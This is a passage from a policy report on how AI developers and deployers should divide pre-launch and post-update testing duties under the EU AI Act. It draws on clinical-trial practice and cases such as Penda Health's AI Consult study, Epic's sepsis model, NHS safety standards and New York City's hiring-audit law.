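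Selling early also brings a longer-lasting advantage. If the first copy of a system reaches the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will apply to that type and model only once its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers deployers too, so a bank using an old version might never acquire the duties in Article 26. How long the exemption lasts in practice depends on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. If a developer updates its product every few months, that may matter more than the date of sale.

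### When a deployer takes over the developer's duties

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, amended text). If the bank sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants, the bank, rather than the chatbot's maker, is the provider of the ranking system.

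That is fair to the chatbot's developer, which may know nothing about the bank's plans, but the bank now has to show that a system it did not build meets the Act's requirements. The Omnibus therefore specifies that the original developer must supply the bank with technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, "including for testing and validation". This is close to a right to the means of testing. The ICH guideline gives sponsors that right over their service providers, but AI customers rarely get it from standard terms.

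The right has a large exception. If the original developer has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, the developer does not have to cooperate with the bank or give it documents. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. There is a case for the exception, because a developer that warned its customers against a use should not have to help with it. But a bank that ignores the warning would have all the legal duties without any right to the information it needs to perform them. The Act therefore gives the bank good reason not to use the system this way.

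A company that builds its own high-risk tool on another firm's model is in a somewhat better position. It is the provider from the start, and it must have a written agreement with the model's supplier specifying the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The exception for warned customers does not apply to this agreement. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

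The Omnibus added fines for breaching these duties to cooperate and to make an agreement, but what a supplier must agree to is still fairly vague. The text refers to "necessary" information and the state of the art, and protects trade secrets when an original developer hands over documents. It does not expressly require notice before the supplier changes the model. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. In June 2026 it was still working on guidelines about responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the Brussels think tank CERRE.

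### What a deployer must do

If the bank buys the finished ranking tool and uses it as intended, the developer remains the provider and the bank's duties come from Article 26. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the bank must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform workers and applicants that it uses the tool.

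If the bank has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authority. It does not need the developer's permission to suspend. A public agency must also check that a system is in the EU database before using it, and may not use the system if it is missing.

Article 26 contains no express duty to test the tool before use. A bank could read the instructions, appoint a qualified supervisor and turn the tool on for every vacancy the same day. Monitoring would begin only then, with real applicants. The developer will have tested the product, but probably not with this bank's recruiters or its mix of applicants.

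The instructions could fill part of this gap. The bank must follow them when using the tool, so if they require a trial on the bank's own past applications before launch, the bank arguably has a legal duty to run one. The developer could then assign testing to its customers with the Act's backing, though it would still have its own duties. Much would depend on whether the instructions gave a method and a pass mark or only advised customers to test thoroughly.

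The law also stops short of requiring deployers to test for discrimination. Such testing may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, which data protection law restricts. The Omnibus now allows deployers of high-risk systems to process this data, with safeguards, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This removes one excuse the bank might have for not testing, but the same provision states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

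Some deployers do not seem to realise that Article 26 gives them duties. A practitioner who helps companies prepare for the Act describes this attitude in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, where one heading reads "That is the vendor's job". The article draws on one adviser's experience with clients, so it can't show how common the mistake is. The mistake is understandable, since providers have the longer and more technical list of duties.

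### Two authorities for one system

The bank and the developer may also answer to different authorities. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. If the ranking tool is one of these, the AI Office supervises the developer. A national authority supervises the bank, unless the bank and the developer belong to the same corporate group.

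Suppose the tool starts to reject older applicants, and nobody knows whether the model or the bank's settings are the cause. The national authority can examine the bank, but if it suspects the developer, it has to ask the AI Office to act and may wait up to four months to hear whether it will. The two must cooperate, and the AI Office's powers include inspections and orders for access to the system. But four months is a long time to leave a hiring tool running, and each company has an incentive to blame the other.

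It is also not entirely clear who approves a real-world test of such a tool. Article 60 still refers to the authority in the country where the test takes place, but the Omnibus gives the AI Office the role of a market surveillance authority for these systems, which suggests that the plan should go there instead. A developer would be wise to ask both authorities before starting the 30-day period.

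### What contracts can and cannot change

Microsoft's and OpenAI's terms leave testing to the customer. Under the AI Act, the effect of such terms depends on what the customer does with the product.

If the bank turns a general chatbot into a ranking tool, the clause mostly matches the law, because the bank is the provider and has to establish that the tool complies. If the bank buys a finished ranking tool, the developer is the provider whatever the contract says about responsibility for outputs. A clause could still affect which of them ends up paying. For instance, if the bank promised to reimburse the developer for claims by applicants, an applicant could sue the developer, which could then claim the money back from the bank. Article 60(9) does not expressly forbid such a promise for a pre-sale test, although other law might.

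The Act lets a contract reallocate a provider's duties in one situation. A company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. This is Article 25's closest equivalent to the written transfer of duties in drug trials. But the article does not require a list of the duties, and it does not specify whether an authority must accept the contract's allocation or whether the contract binds only the two companies.

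Outside the high-risk category, the contract assigns nearly all the responsibilities. A company that uses a general AI assistant to draft customer letters has no duties under Article 26, so the terms it accepted may be the only document that mentions testing. OpenAI's indemnity excludes beta services, so its customers have the least protection when they use its least-tested products.

### Duties that nobody clearly holds

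The most important missing duty is to test a finished system where people will use it. The developer must meet the Act's product requirements and the deployer must monitor the system after launch, but Article 26 does not require a trial in between. A contract clause requiring the customer to "test thoroughly" assigns the testing but does not make anyone responsible for checking that it was done.

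Responsibility for retesting after an update is almost as unclear. A developer that significantly changes its own high-risk system must comply with the Act again, but smaller changes can still disrupt a particular deployer's work, as a new version of Penda's tool did. Article 26 does not require deployers to repeat their tests when the version changes, and the Microsoft and OpenAI clauses do not commit the developer to repeating them for the customer.

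No one is clearly required to report bad results from a trial that ends without a purchase, either. If the bank tries the tool on a thousand old applications, finds that it marks down women who took maternity leave, and decides not to buy it, the bank may not count as a deployer. Article 26 would then not require it to warn the developer or the authority. The next bank could run the same trial on fewer applications and miss the problem.

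## Dividing the tests and writing the division down

The EU AI Act requires a developer and a deployer to agree on their roles before they test a high-risk system on real people, but it doesn't specify which tests each should run. For most other AI products, they have even less guidance. They can settle much of the division by asking who knows the model, who knows the setting, who can change the system, who can stop it and who will be harmed if it fails.

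Suppose a developer has built an assistant that summarises patient notes, and a group of 20 hospitals wants to try it. A doctor starting a night shift would read half a page about each patient instead of the whole file. This would save time, but it is dangerous because the summary could leave out something the doctor needs to know.

### Who should run which test

The developer knows how it built the assistant and where earlier versions went wrong. It should run the tests whose results would be much the same in any hospital, such as whether the assistant invents diagnoses or turns "no known allergies" into an allergy. If every hospital ran these tests, the group would pay for the same work 20 times, and each hospital would probably use fewer cases than the developer could.

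A hospital knows its own abbreviations, its record system and how its doctors work. Penda Health's experience with the AI Consult tool shows how hard these are to guess from outside. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda first considered having the tool check a visit when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. In testing, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by then and found it awkward to take them back. After the launch, Penda staff who sat with clinicians found that the tool had become slow, partly because so many people were using it at once. Nobody had seen this in earlier testing. Penda rewrote the code until an answer took less than three seconds on average.

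Penda could fix that problem because it had built the tool, but it could not have retrained the underlying model. Similarly, the 20 hospitals could change a note template or a setting, but only the developer could stop the assistant from leaving out drug doses. The hospitals therefore have to send the developer their results in enough detail for it to reproduce the fault. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim reports a similar point from a discussion in Singapore between industry, government and academia, that developers are often best placed to correct a failure that affects the whole system.

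Both the hospital and the developer need the power to stop the assistant's use. Hospital staff will usually see an injury first, and they can go back to reading full files the same evening. The developer may be the only one to notice that several hospitals have reported the same error, and it can switch the assistant off everywhere.

Patients would suffer most from a bad summary, and they run none of the tests. That is a good reason to give someone with no stake in the sale the power to halt deployment, though it doesn't help to choose between the developer and the hospital. A developer that loses no money when a summary is wrong also has less reason to pay for good tests.

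These considerations often favour different organisations. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, neither the supplier nor the user of an AI system has both knowledge and control at the same time. A hospital, for example, may have to run a test that makes sense only with information from the developer, so the written division should cover that information as well as the test.

Another useful guide is how easy a result is to check. In Hydari and Muzaffar's theory, AI work can move easily to another firm when the output is easy to verify and responsibility for it can move too. The developer could leave the hospitals to measure how quickly summaries appear, because it could confirm the answer from the computer logs. Checking whether a summary omitted something important requires clinical judgement and another reading of the file. For that test, the developer should re-read a sample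 of files itself, or pay someone to do it, before relying on a hospital's finding that the assistant passed.

### Who should answer for the tests

Deciding who runs a test doesn't settle who must answer for it. Some people would have the developer answer for every test it hands over, as a sponsor does under the international drug trial guideline. The developer decided that the product was ready to try, and it earns money from every hospital that buys it. If it could transfer duties by contract, it would have reason to transfer the expensive ones, and customers often can't refuse. Norhashim describes "take it or leave it" contracts in a market where developers differ too little for customers to shop around.

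The participants in Singapore also asked whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. A component maker takes design decisions that only it fully understands, so it is fair to trace a defect back to the maker. The note-summarising assistant looks much more like a component. If the developer answers for everything, an injured patient also knows whom to hold responsible. But the developer would then have to answer for a hospital that ignored its instructions, and it might respond by dictating how hospitals work or by refusing to supply small ones.

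Others argue that the deployer should be accountable, because the risk depends on the use. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) proposed that the operator, the party that deploys an algorithm, should be able to verify that it works as the operator intends and to find and correct harmful outcomes. The same model can draft a newsletter or summarise a list of medicines, and only the organisation using it decides which task it does and how far anyone relies on the result. A developer held accountable for thousands of uses it never saw would probably forbid many good ones. Deployers such as hospitals also already have regulators and complaint procedures.

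This view also prevents deployers from escaping responsibility by blaming their software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument and held that an organisation takes on responsibility when it deploys such a system and uses its output.

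But a hospital can't easily find a fault in a model it can't inspect. ITIF (2018), a US think tank, reported on a panel where Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution agreed that operators should be accountable, but argued that developers also needed some responsibility for keeping their systems free from bias.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. The organisation using the AI would still bear the main responsibility, but developers and integrators would answer for the risks they shaped. (Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would add to developers' duties.) The main attraction of this approach is that it avoids blaming anyone for something they could neither know about nor prevent. It also fits NTIA's advice that developers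 tell deployers about intended uses and that deployers report back on how they have refined a system and what effects it has had.

The weakness of dividing the tests is that each party can dispute its share after an accident. The paper accepts that a failure may result from several choices that were each reasonable, so nobody is fully to blame. Every company may then have a decent defence against an injured patient's claim.

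For the note-summarising assistant, all three approaches would let hospital staff run the trial on the wards. If the developer had to answer for everything, it would be responsible even for a trial that the hospital ran badly, so it would have to supervise closely. Under a deployer-only rule, the hospital would answer for its own trial and for relying on weak laboratory tests by the developer. Under shared responsibility, the hospital would answer for the ward trial, and the developer would answer for the laboratory tests and for disclosing their results honestly.

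The three ways of assigning responsibility would also treat a model update differently. If the developer answered for everything, it would be responsible for all the retesting. If deployers answered for everything, the hospital would be responsible for it. If they shared responsibility, the developer would give notice of the update and repeat its general tests, and the hospital would rerun its own cases.

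Sharing responsibility produces the most sensible division of work, but only for duties that have been listed. It is reasonable to make the developer responsible for anything left out, because the developer usually writes the contract and has seen other customers' problems, so it is better placed to spot an omission.

### A duty table for 20 hospitals

The developer and the hospital group agree on a three-month test. The developer pays for tests that support claims it will make to other customers, and the group pays for the work it would do with any new software. In the table, "group" means the hospital group's head office.

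| Duty | Performs | Checks | Pays | May halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for invented and missing facts on stored notes | Developer | Group, with notes the developer hasn't seen | Developer | Developer |
| Disclose known failures and unsuitable uses | Developer | Group | Developer | Group |
| Record the configuration and keep it fixed | Developer | Group's IT staff | Developer | Group |
| Obtain ethical approval and inform patients | Group | Ethics committee | Group | Ethics committee |
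| Try the assistant on the hospital's own old notes | Each hospital | Developer, on a sample | Developer | That hospital |
| Train doctors and watch how they use summaries | Each hospital | Group | Group | That hospital |
| Compare live summaries with full files | Outside physicians | A second physician, on a sample | Developer | Group |
| Review injuries and near misses | Each hospital | Outside safety panel | Developer and group, half each | Safety panel |
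| Retest after the developer changes the assistant | Developer, then each hospital | Group | Developer | Group |
| Retest after a hospital changes its record system | That hospital | Developer | Group | That hospital |

Outside physicians judge the live summaries because both companies have reasons to want a good result. The developer wants a sale, and the group may have promised its doctors shorter nights. Each hospital should also be free to withdraw at any time without a financial penalty, since a penalty would discourage it from using its right to halt.

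Suppose the last row were missing, and one hospital moved allergies from the doctors' written notes to a separate field. The assistant reads only the written notes, so its summaries would look as tidy as before but no longer mention allergies. A doctor relying on one could give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. Available data does change in the middle of tests. In Penda's study, the field for the patient's main complaint was missing after 9 April, so the researchers had to leave later visits out of part of their analysis.

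Suppose first that the agreement leaves unlisted duties with the developer, as the US drug rule leaves them with the sponsor. The developer should then have retested the assistant, even though nobody had told it about the new field. It might object that it could not keep a duty it never had, just as obtaining consent was never the sponsor's job. The parties could prevent that argument by stating in the agreement that the developer is responsible for any test not on the list. That clause would give the developer a strong reason to ask beforehand what the hospitals might change, and to build in a warning for when expected information disappears.

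If the agreement doesn't mention retesting, neither side has promised to do it. The patient would probably complain to the hospital, which gave the penicillin. The hospital would blame the assistant, and the developer would point to its standard terms, where it tells customers to test thoroughly. A court might eventually divide the cost between them. Until then, another hospital could make the same change to its records with no one responsible for checking the summaries.

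With or without a fallback clause, the agreement needs a rule that whoever plans a change gives the other side notice before making it.

### How Penda and OpenAI divided a real test

Penda's first study of AI Consult ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda assigned access at random within each clinic, giving it to 57 clinicians and not to the other 49. For those 49, the tool ran in "shadow mode", checking their notes and logging alerts without showing them to the clinicians.

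Penda recorded 87,931 visits in that period, of which 52,409 were eligible. In 40,745 of these, patients had agreed to let their data be used for research. The researchers then removed 1,166 visits in which clinicians from both groups had seen the patient, leaving 39,579. The published total of 39,849 seems to be a mistake. Korom and colleagues count 20,589 visits with the tool, whereas OpenAI gives 20,859, with two digits swapped. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

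A panel of 108 physicians rated 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests, in addition to making fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. Such disagreement adds noise, which is more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one. During the first month, before Penda began coaching its staff, clinicians with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

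Penda did most of the practical work. Its quality team wrote the specification, and Penda developed the tool with the company that supplies its electronic records. Penda's staff tried to break the tool before launch, then trained the clinicians and monitored the results. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and chose the physician raters. Of the paper's 18 authors, ten worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI.

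The "Checks" column is weaker here than in the hospital table because the two organisations that stood to gain most from a good result analysed the results together. Random assignment and raters who did not know the group assignments limited how far this could distort the findings, and the researchers published their analysis code. Those protections did not extend to the reports of harm, which Penda's own team studied.

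There were 12 such reports, seven from the group with the tool and five from the group without it. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. But two patients died after the tool had produced red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group without the tool and could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen. The infant's clinician had the tool, but red alerts were not reliably visible so early in the study, and it is unclear whether anyone saw them.

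Penda's managers could view the tool's output, so in principle someone could have been assigned to act on hidden red alerts. But Penda was making more than 8,000 calls to the model a day, nobody yet knew how useful the alerts were, and acting on them would have made the groups harder to compare. Still, when a warning system is tested with its alerts hidden, a written plan should state before the test begins whether anyone will read the most serious ones.

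The follow-up trial by Agweyu and colleagues separated the roles much more clearly. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial, and the Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Research assistants from outside Penda phoned the patients, and a panel of six family physicians judged the outcomes. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. The panel in the hospital table has more power because it can halt the test itself.

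The expert panel also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 4.2% of them as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Penda's earlier audit of 100 outputs had found none harmful. The two results don't contradict each other, because the audit covered an older version and wasn't limited to red alerts. But the audit was also small. If 1% of outputs were harmful, a sample of 100 would contain no harmful outputs more than a third of the time.

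### Limits of the clinical trial comparison

Unlike a pill, an AI tool can change during or after its trial. Penda changed AI Consult's instructions, alert thresholds and code during the study's first month, and had designed the tool to make swapping models easy. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patients in July 2025, and the journal accepted their paper in June 2026, a long wait when developers may release several models in a year.

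This is a good reason not to treat an AI trial as lasting proof of safety. The case for a written division of duties still holds, because a product that keeps changing creates more work that somebody can forget. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-phase framework for medical AI in which randomised trials belong to the launch phase. A maintenance phase follows, with continued monitoring as medical practice and patients change.

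Penda treated the first month as a period of adjustment and based its main results on the weeks after it. The hospital group could go further and agree in advance how much retesting each kind of change requires. New wording on a button might need none. Revised instructions might mean rerunning a few hundred saved cases, and a new model might mean another pilot. A full trial after every update would cost too much, and the next update might arrive before the trial finished.

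A more awkward difference is that the deployer is usually a customer. A drug company can drop a hospital that runs its trial badly, but an AI developer that drops a deployer for poor testing loses a buyer. The customer may also prefer not to monitor the system closely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that light monitoring lets an organisation claim ignorance of a problem, while thorough monitoring produces evidence against the organisation.

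The parties can reduce this problem by signing the test agreement separately from any purchase, having the developer pay for the testing, and leaving the hospitals free to withdraw. They could also bring in an outside sponsor, as PATH was in Kenya. That is realistic for a large trial but probably not for a small firm trying out a writing tool.

Customers can sometimes secure better terms when a regulator holds them responsible. UK financial rules require firms that outsource their IT to ensure that suppliers disclose important developments and give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. Norhashim reports that banks negotiate specific terms with AI developers because the banks are directly liable for failures. This is an argument for holding deployers responsible, at least when they are big enough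 to bargain. A small clinic can seldom bargain like a bank, and even a large customer has to know what to ask for. Laws on unfair contract terms may limit how much risk a developer can pass on, but they don't give the clinic the information it needs to test the system.

The comparison is weakest on approval, because most AI tests can begin as soon as the two companies are ready. Even in medicine, approval may depend on how the organisers describe the work. Penda treated its first rollout as ordinary quality improvement, and the ethics committee accepted the clinics' general consent form for the research on it. In the follow-up trial, patients gave written consent after hearing that an AI tool might assist their clinician. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit, so the approvals came from an ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission.

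An AI test can still follow much of the trial procedure. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a test in the Google Health app that compared AI tools for helping patients prepare for a medical appointment. An institutional review board approved the study, participants gave electronic consent before enrolling, and the researchers registered it on ClinicalTrials.gov. Participants took part online through an app, so these steps don't require a hospital or a drug.

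The hospital group could have an ethics committee read its duty table before the test, when a missing row is easy to add. A bank testing the applicant-ranking tool could ask an outside panel to do the same. But a company in a hurry can skip this review where no law requires it. The first outsider to read the agreement may then be a lawyer for someone the system has harmed.

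## Checking that a deployer is able to test

A written division of duties, like the table for the 20 hospitals, depends on each hospital being able to do its share. A hospital might sign the agreement even though nobody on its staff has compared a computer's summary with a patient's file. It could then report that the assistant had passed, and the developer could use that result to reassure other buyers. Drug companies run the same risk with trial sites and contract research organisations (CROs), so they check both before work starts.

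### What a sponsor checks before a trial

US drug regulations require sponsors to choose qualified investigators. Before an investigator joins a trial, the sponsor must collect their curriculum vitae, financial information and a signed statement. In the statement, the investigator names the hospital, laboratories, ethics committee and assisting colleagues, and promises to conduct or supervise the trial personally. The financial information covers any payment that depends on the trial's result.

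Under the international guideline, an investigator should also have enough time, staff and facilities, and should be able to show from the hospital's data that they can recruit enough suitable patients. Sponsors usually check this by sending a questionnaire and then visiting. For the blood pressure drug, a hospital might claim to see 300 suitable patients a year, but its records might show that only 40 meet the protocol's conditions.

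A sponsor considering a CRO often sends auditors. It also needs to know who will do the work, because a firm with an excellent record may assign its newest staff to a small client.

Clinical trial sponsors have a selfish reason to check hospitals carefully, since a regulator may reject data from a badly run one. An AI developer that sells on standard terms loses little if a customer can't test the system, and it may lose a sale by asking whether the customer can.

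### Five checks on a deployer

For the note-summarising assistant, the developer could adapt the sponsor's questions as follows.

| Check | What a trial sponsor asks | What the hospital should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Is the investigator qualified, with enough time and help? | Named people with relevant experience and hours set aside for testing |
| Data | Does the hospital see enough suitable patients? | Recent notes from its own wards, with correct answers agreed by clinicians |
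| Access to the model | Does the investigator have the drug and its safety information? | A test copy of the exact configuration and a list of known failures |
| Independence from the purchase | Does the investigator gain from a good result? | A test leader who did not choose the product and does not report to whoever did |
| Authority to stop | Can the investigator take a patient off the drug? | A named clinician on every shift who can switch the assistant off without asking |

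A certificate is weak evidence of skill. In England, the clinicians who assess the safety of health software typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. The developer would learn more by sending the hospital 50 summaries with ten planted errors and counting how many the staff find. If they find only four, the hospital's report that the assistant made few mistakes would be little evidence of its accuracy.

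The third check requires information that only the developer can supply. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that organisations adopting AI need to test it in their own setting but rarely get the developer information they need to do so. A hospital that fails this check is therefore usually not at fault.

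Independence is difficult in a small organisation, where the person who chose the software may be the only one who understands it. A small hospital could ask someone from another hospital to judge the results. It should also practise using its power to stop the software, because a ward that has relied on summaries for two months may no longer have time in its handover to read full files.

### A sepsis model that needed local testing

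Epic, which supplies many US hospitals with patient record software, also gave them a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. They measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

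Both sets of figures could be accurate. Epic had developed the model on records from three other health systems, and Epic and the Michigan researchers defined the start of sepsis differently. Epic objected that the researchers had not done the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. That may be a fair criticism of the comparison, but it also means that the published accuracy depended on work Epic expected its customers to do. Hundreds of hospitals already had the model, and few had research staff comparable to Michigan's.

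The 0.63 figure is for a version that Epic has since replaced. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and its definition of sepsis, and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use. This probably makes the model fit each hospital better. It also makes the hospital's job harder, because the hospital now has to help build the model as well as test it.

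### How many US hospitals test their models

Some deployers skip testing altogether, as the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of doing with facial recognition. The best evidence on how common this is among hospitals comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers, from 2,425 hospitals, in a paper in the journal *Health Affairs*. According to a summary by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, mostly to forecast inpatients' health. Using their own patient data, 61% of the hospitals with models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias.

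Some of the 56% of these hospitals not counted as checking for bias had probably checked at least one model. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the same survey for the US government. They separated hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models from those that had evaluated only some or a few. In 2023, the shares were 44% and 29% for bias, and 63% and 17% for accuracy. Nong's figures therefore seem to count only hospitals that tested most of their models, a cut-off that *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* used for the 2024 survey. If so, the 56% includes the 29% that had checked some or a few models for bias, which is about half of the group.

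By 2024, 71% of hospitals with models said they had checked all or most of them for accuracy, and 57% said so for bias. Some did not know whether anyone had checked: 15% for accuracy and 21% for bias. By subtraction, about 3% said they had tested none of their models for accuracy. The "don't know" answers are more worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, typically its chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tested a model, it is hard to see who could act on a bad result.

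Three quarters of the hospitals said more than one party was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check financial models. That works if each has a separate task, but four parties that share one task could easily leave it undone.

The survey relied on hospitals' own descriptions of their testing. Nobody inspected the tests, so a quick spreadsheet check would count the same as a careful study of a year's patients. Only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to account for differences in size and type, but hospitals that take testing seriously may still have been more likely to respond.

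The questions about testing also concerned predictive models, which mostly produce a score or a category. Hospitals have since quickly adopted systems that write text. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. A third used AI to summarise patients' charts when one nurse hands over to another, which is close to what the note-summarising assistant does. A hospital can check a sepsis score against what happened to the patient, but to check a summary, somebody has to read the file and decide what the summary should have included. A hospital that can test predictive models may therefore not be able to test generative ones.

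### Software without safety documents in England

England has gone further than the United States by making safety assessment of health software a legal duty for both the maker and the organisation that deploys it. The DCB0129 standard requires the maker to assess the clinical risks of its product, and DCB0160 requires each National Health Service (NHS) organisation to assess the risks of using that product in its own setting. Buyers can reuse the maker's assessment, but each organisation must write its own DCB0160 assessment, even if another has already assessed the same software.

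In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 to find out how often this happens. Of the 204 that replied, 178 said how many digital tools they had in use, for a total of 14,747. This total counts a product once for each organisation that uses it.

Only 17% of the tools with usable data had both safety documents, and 70% had neither. In the median organisation, about a quarter of the tools had both. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance. The study's headline figure of more than 10,000 tools without any documented assurance is an extrapolation, because many organisations gave only a total. Organisations that answered every question reported 5,982 such tools.

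These figures measure missing documents, not missing tests. A hospital that tried out a tool carefully but wrote nothing down would appear as non-compliant. One that copied another hospital's assessment would appear as compliant, because the researchers didn't judge the quality of the documents. They also counted all digital health tools, including old record systems, so the figures don't show how often hospitals assess AI. Two of the four researchers have businesses that sell clinical safety services, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, though the figures came from the NHS organisations themselves.

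The replies show how the duty went unmet. One organisation did not ask for the maker's assessment when buying software because "suppliers should provide this by default", and it did not record whether they had. Others thought that the standards covered only their main record systems. One trust, which had started its safety process in 2022, applied it only to new software and upgrades. About three quarters of the tools lacked the maker's assessment and 78% lacked the user's, so requiring two documents gave patients little extra protection. If buyers had insisted on seeing the maker's assessment, they would have caught many of these cases before installation.

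Without such checks, faults can go unnoticed for years. Oskrochi and colleagues describe an error in how one record system converted medical codes for QRISK2, which calculates a person's risk of heart disease. The error caused wrong results for seven years and affected more than 260,000 people. A local test on a few dozen patients with known risks might have exposed it.

No central body tracks whether NHS organisations comply with the standards. In a further analysis, reported by BMJ Group in August 2026, the same researchers warned that nobody routinely monitors or enforces them. A developer that wants to rely on an English hospital's safety assessment should therefore ask to read it.

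### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City tried to make deployers' tests visible to the public. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

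For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in the city, and 14 of the reports came from those employers. Gerchick et al. (2025) later searched for all audits up to November 2024 and found 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

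Both counts cover only published reports, so they don't measure how many employers tested their tools. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its use. The law applies if the tool's output outweighs every other factor in the decision, so two employers could use the same tool in different ways and only one would need an audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

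In a companion study, auditors said that some employers had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result could help an applicant to sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. US employers commonly treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's. Only nine of the 386 comparisons in the published reports fell below that threshold, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market do, so the published results are probably skewed towards favourable ones.

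The state comptroller then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential ones. The staff also called the city's public helpline with test complaints, and 75% of these never reached the department.

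The comptroller's staff checked the content of the published tests rather than counting how many employers had published one. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. All 32 companies had published something, so they were probably among the more diligent. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted most of the recommendations but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about.

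The law also gives the duty to the party with less access. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies elsewhere, and most employers lease their tools. Usually neither the employer nor its auditor sees the model's training data or inner workings. Many of these employers would have failed the access check from the start, and the law does not require the developer to help them.

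### Choosing an evaluator

An evaluator doesn't buy the system it tests, but it has its own reason to please the developer, which may hire it again. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) says AEF-1 covers model access, contingent compensation and recusal.

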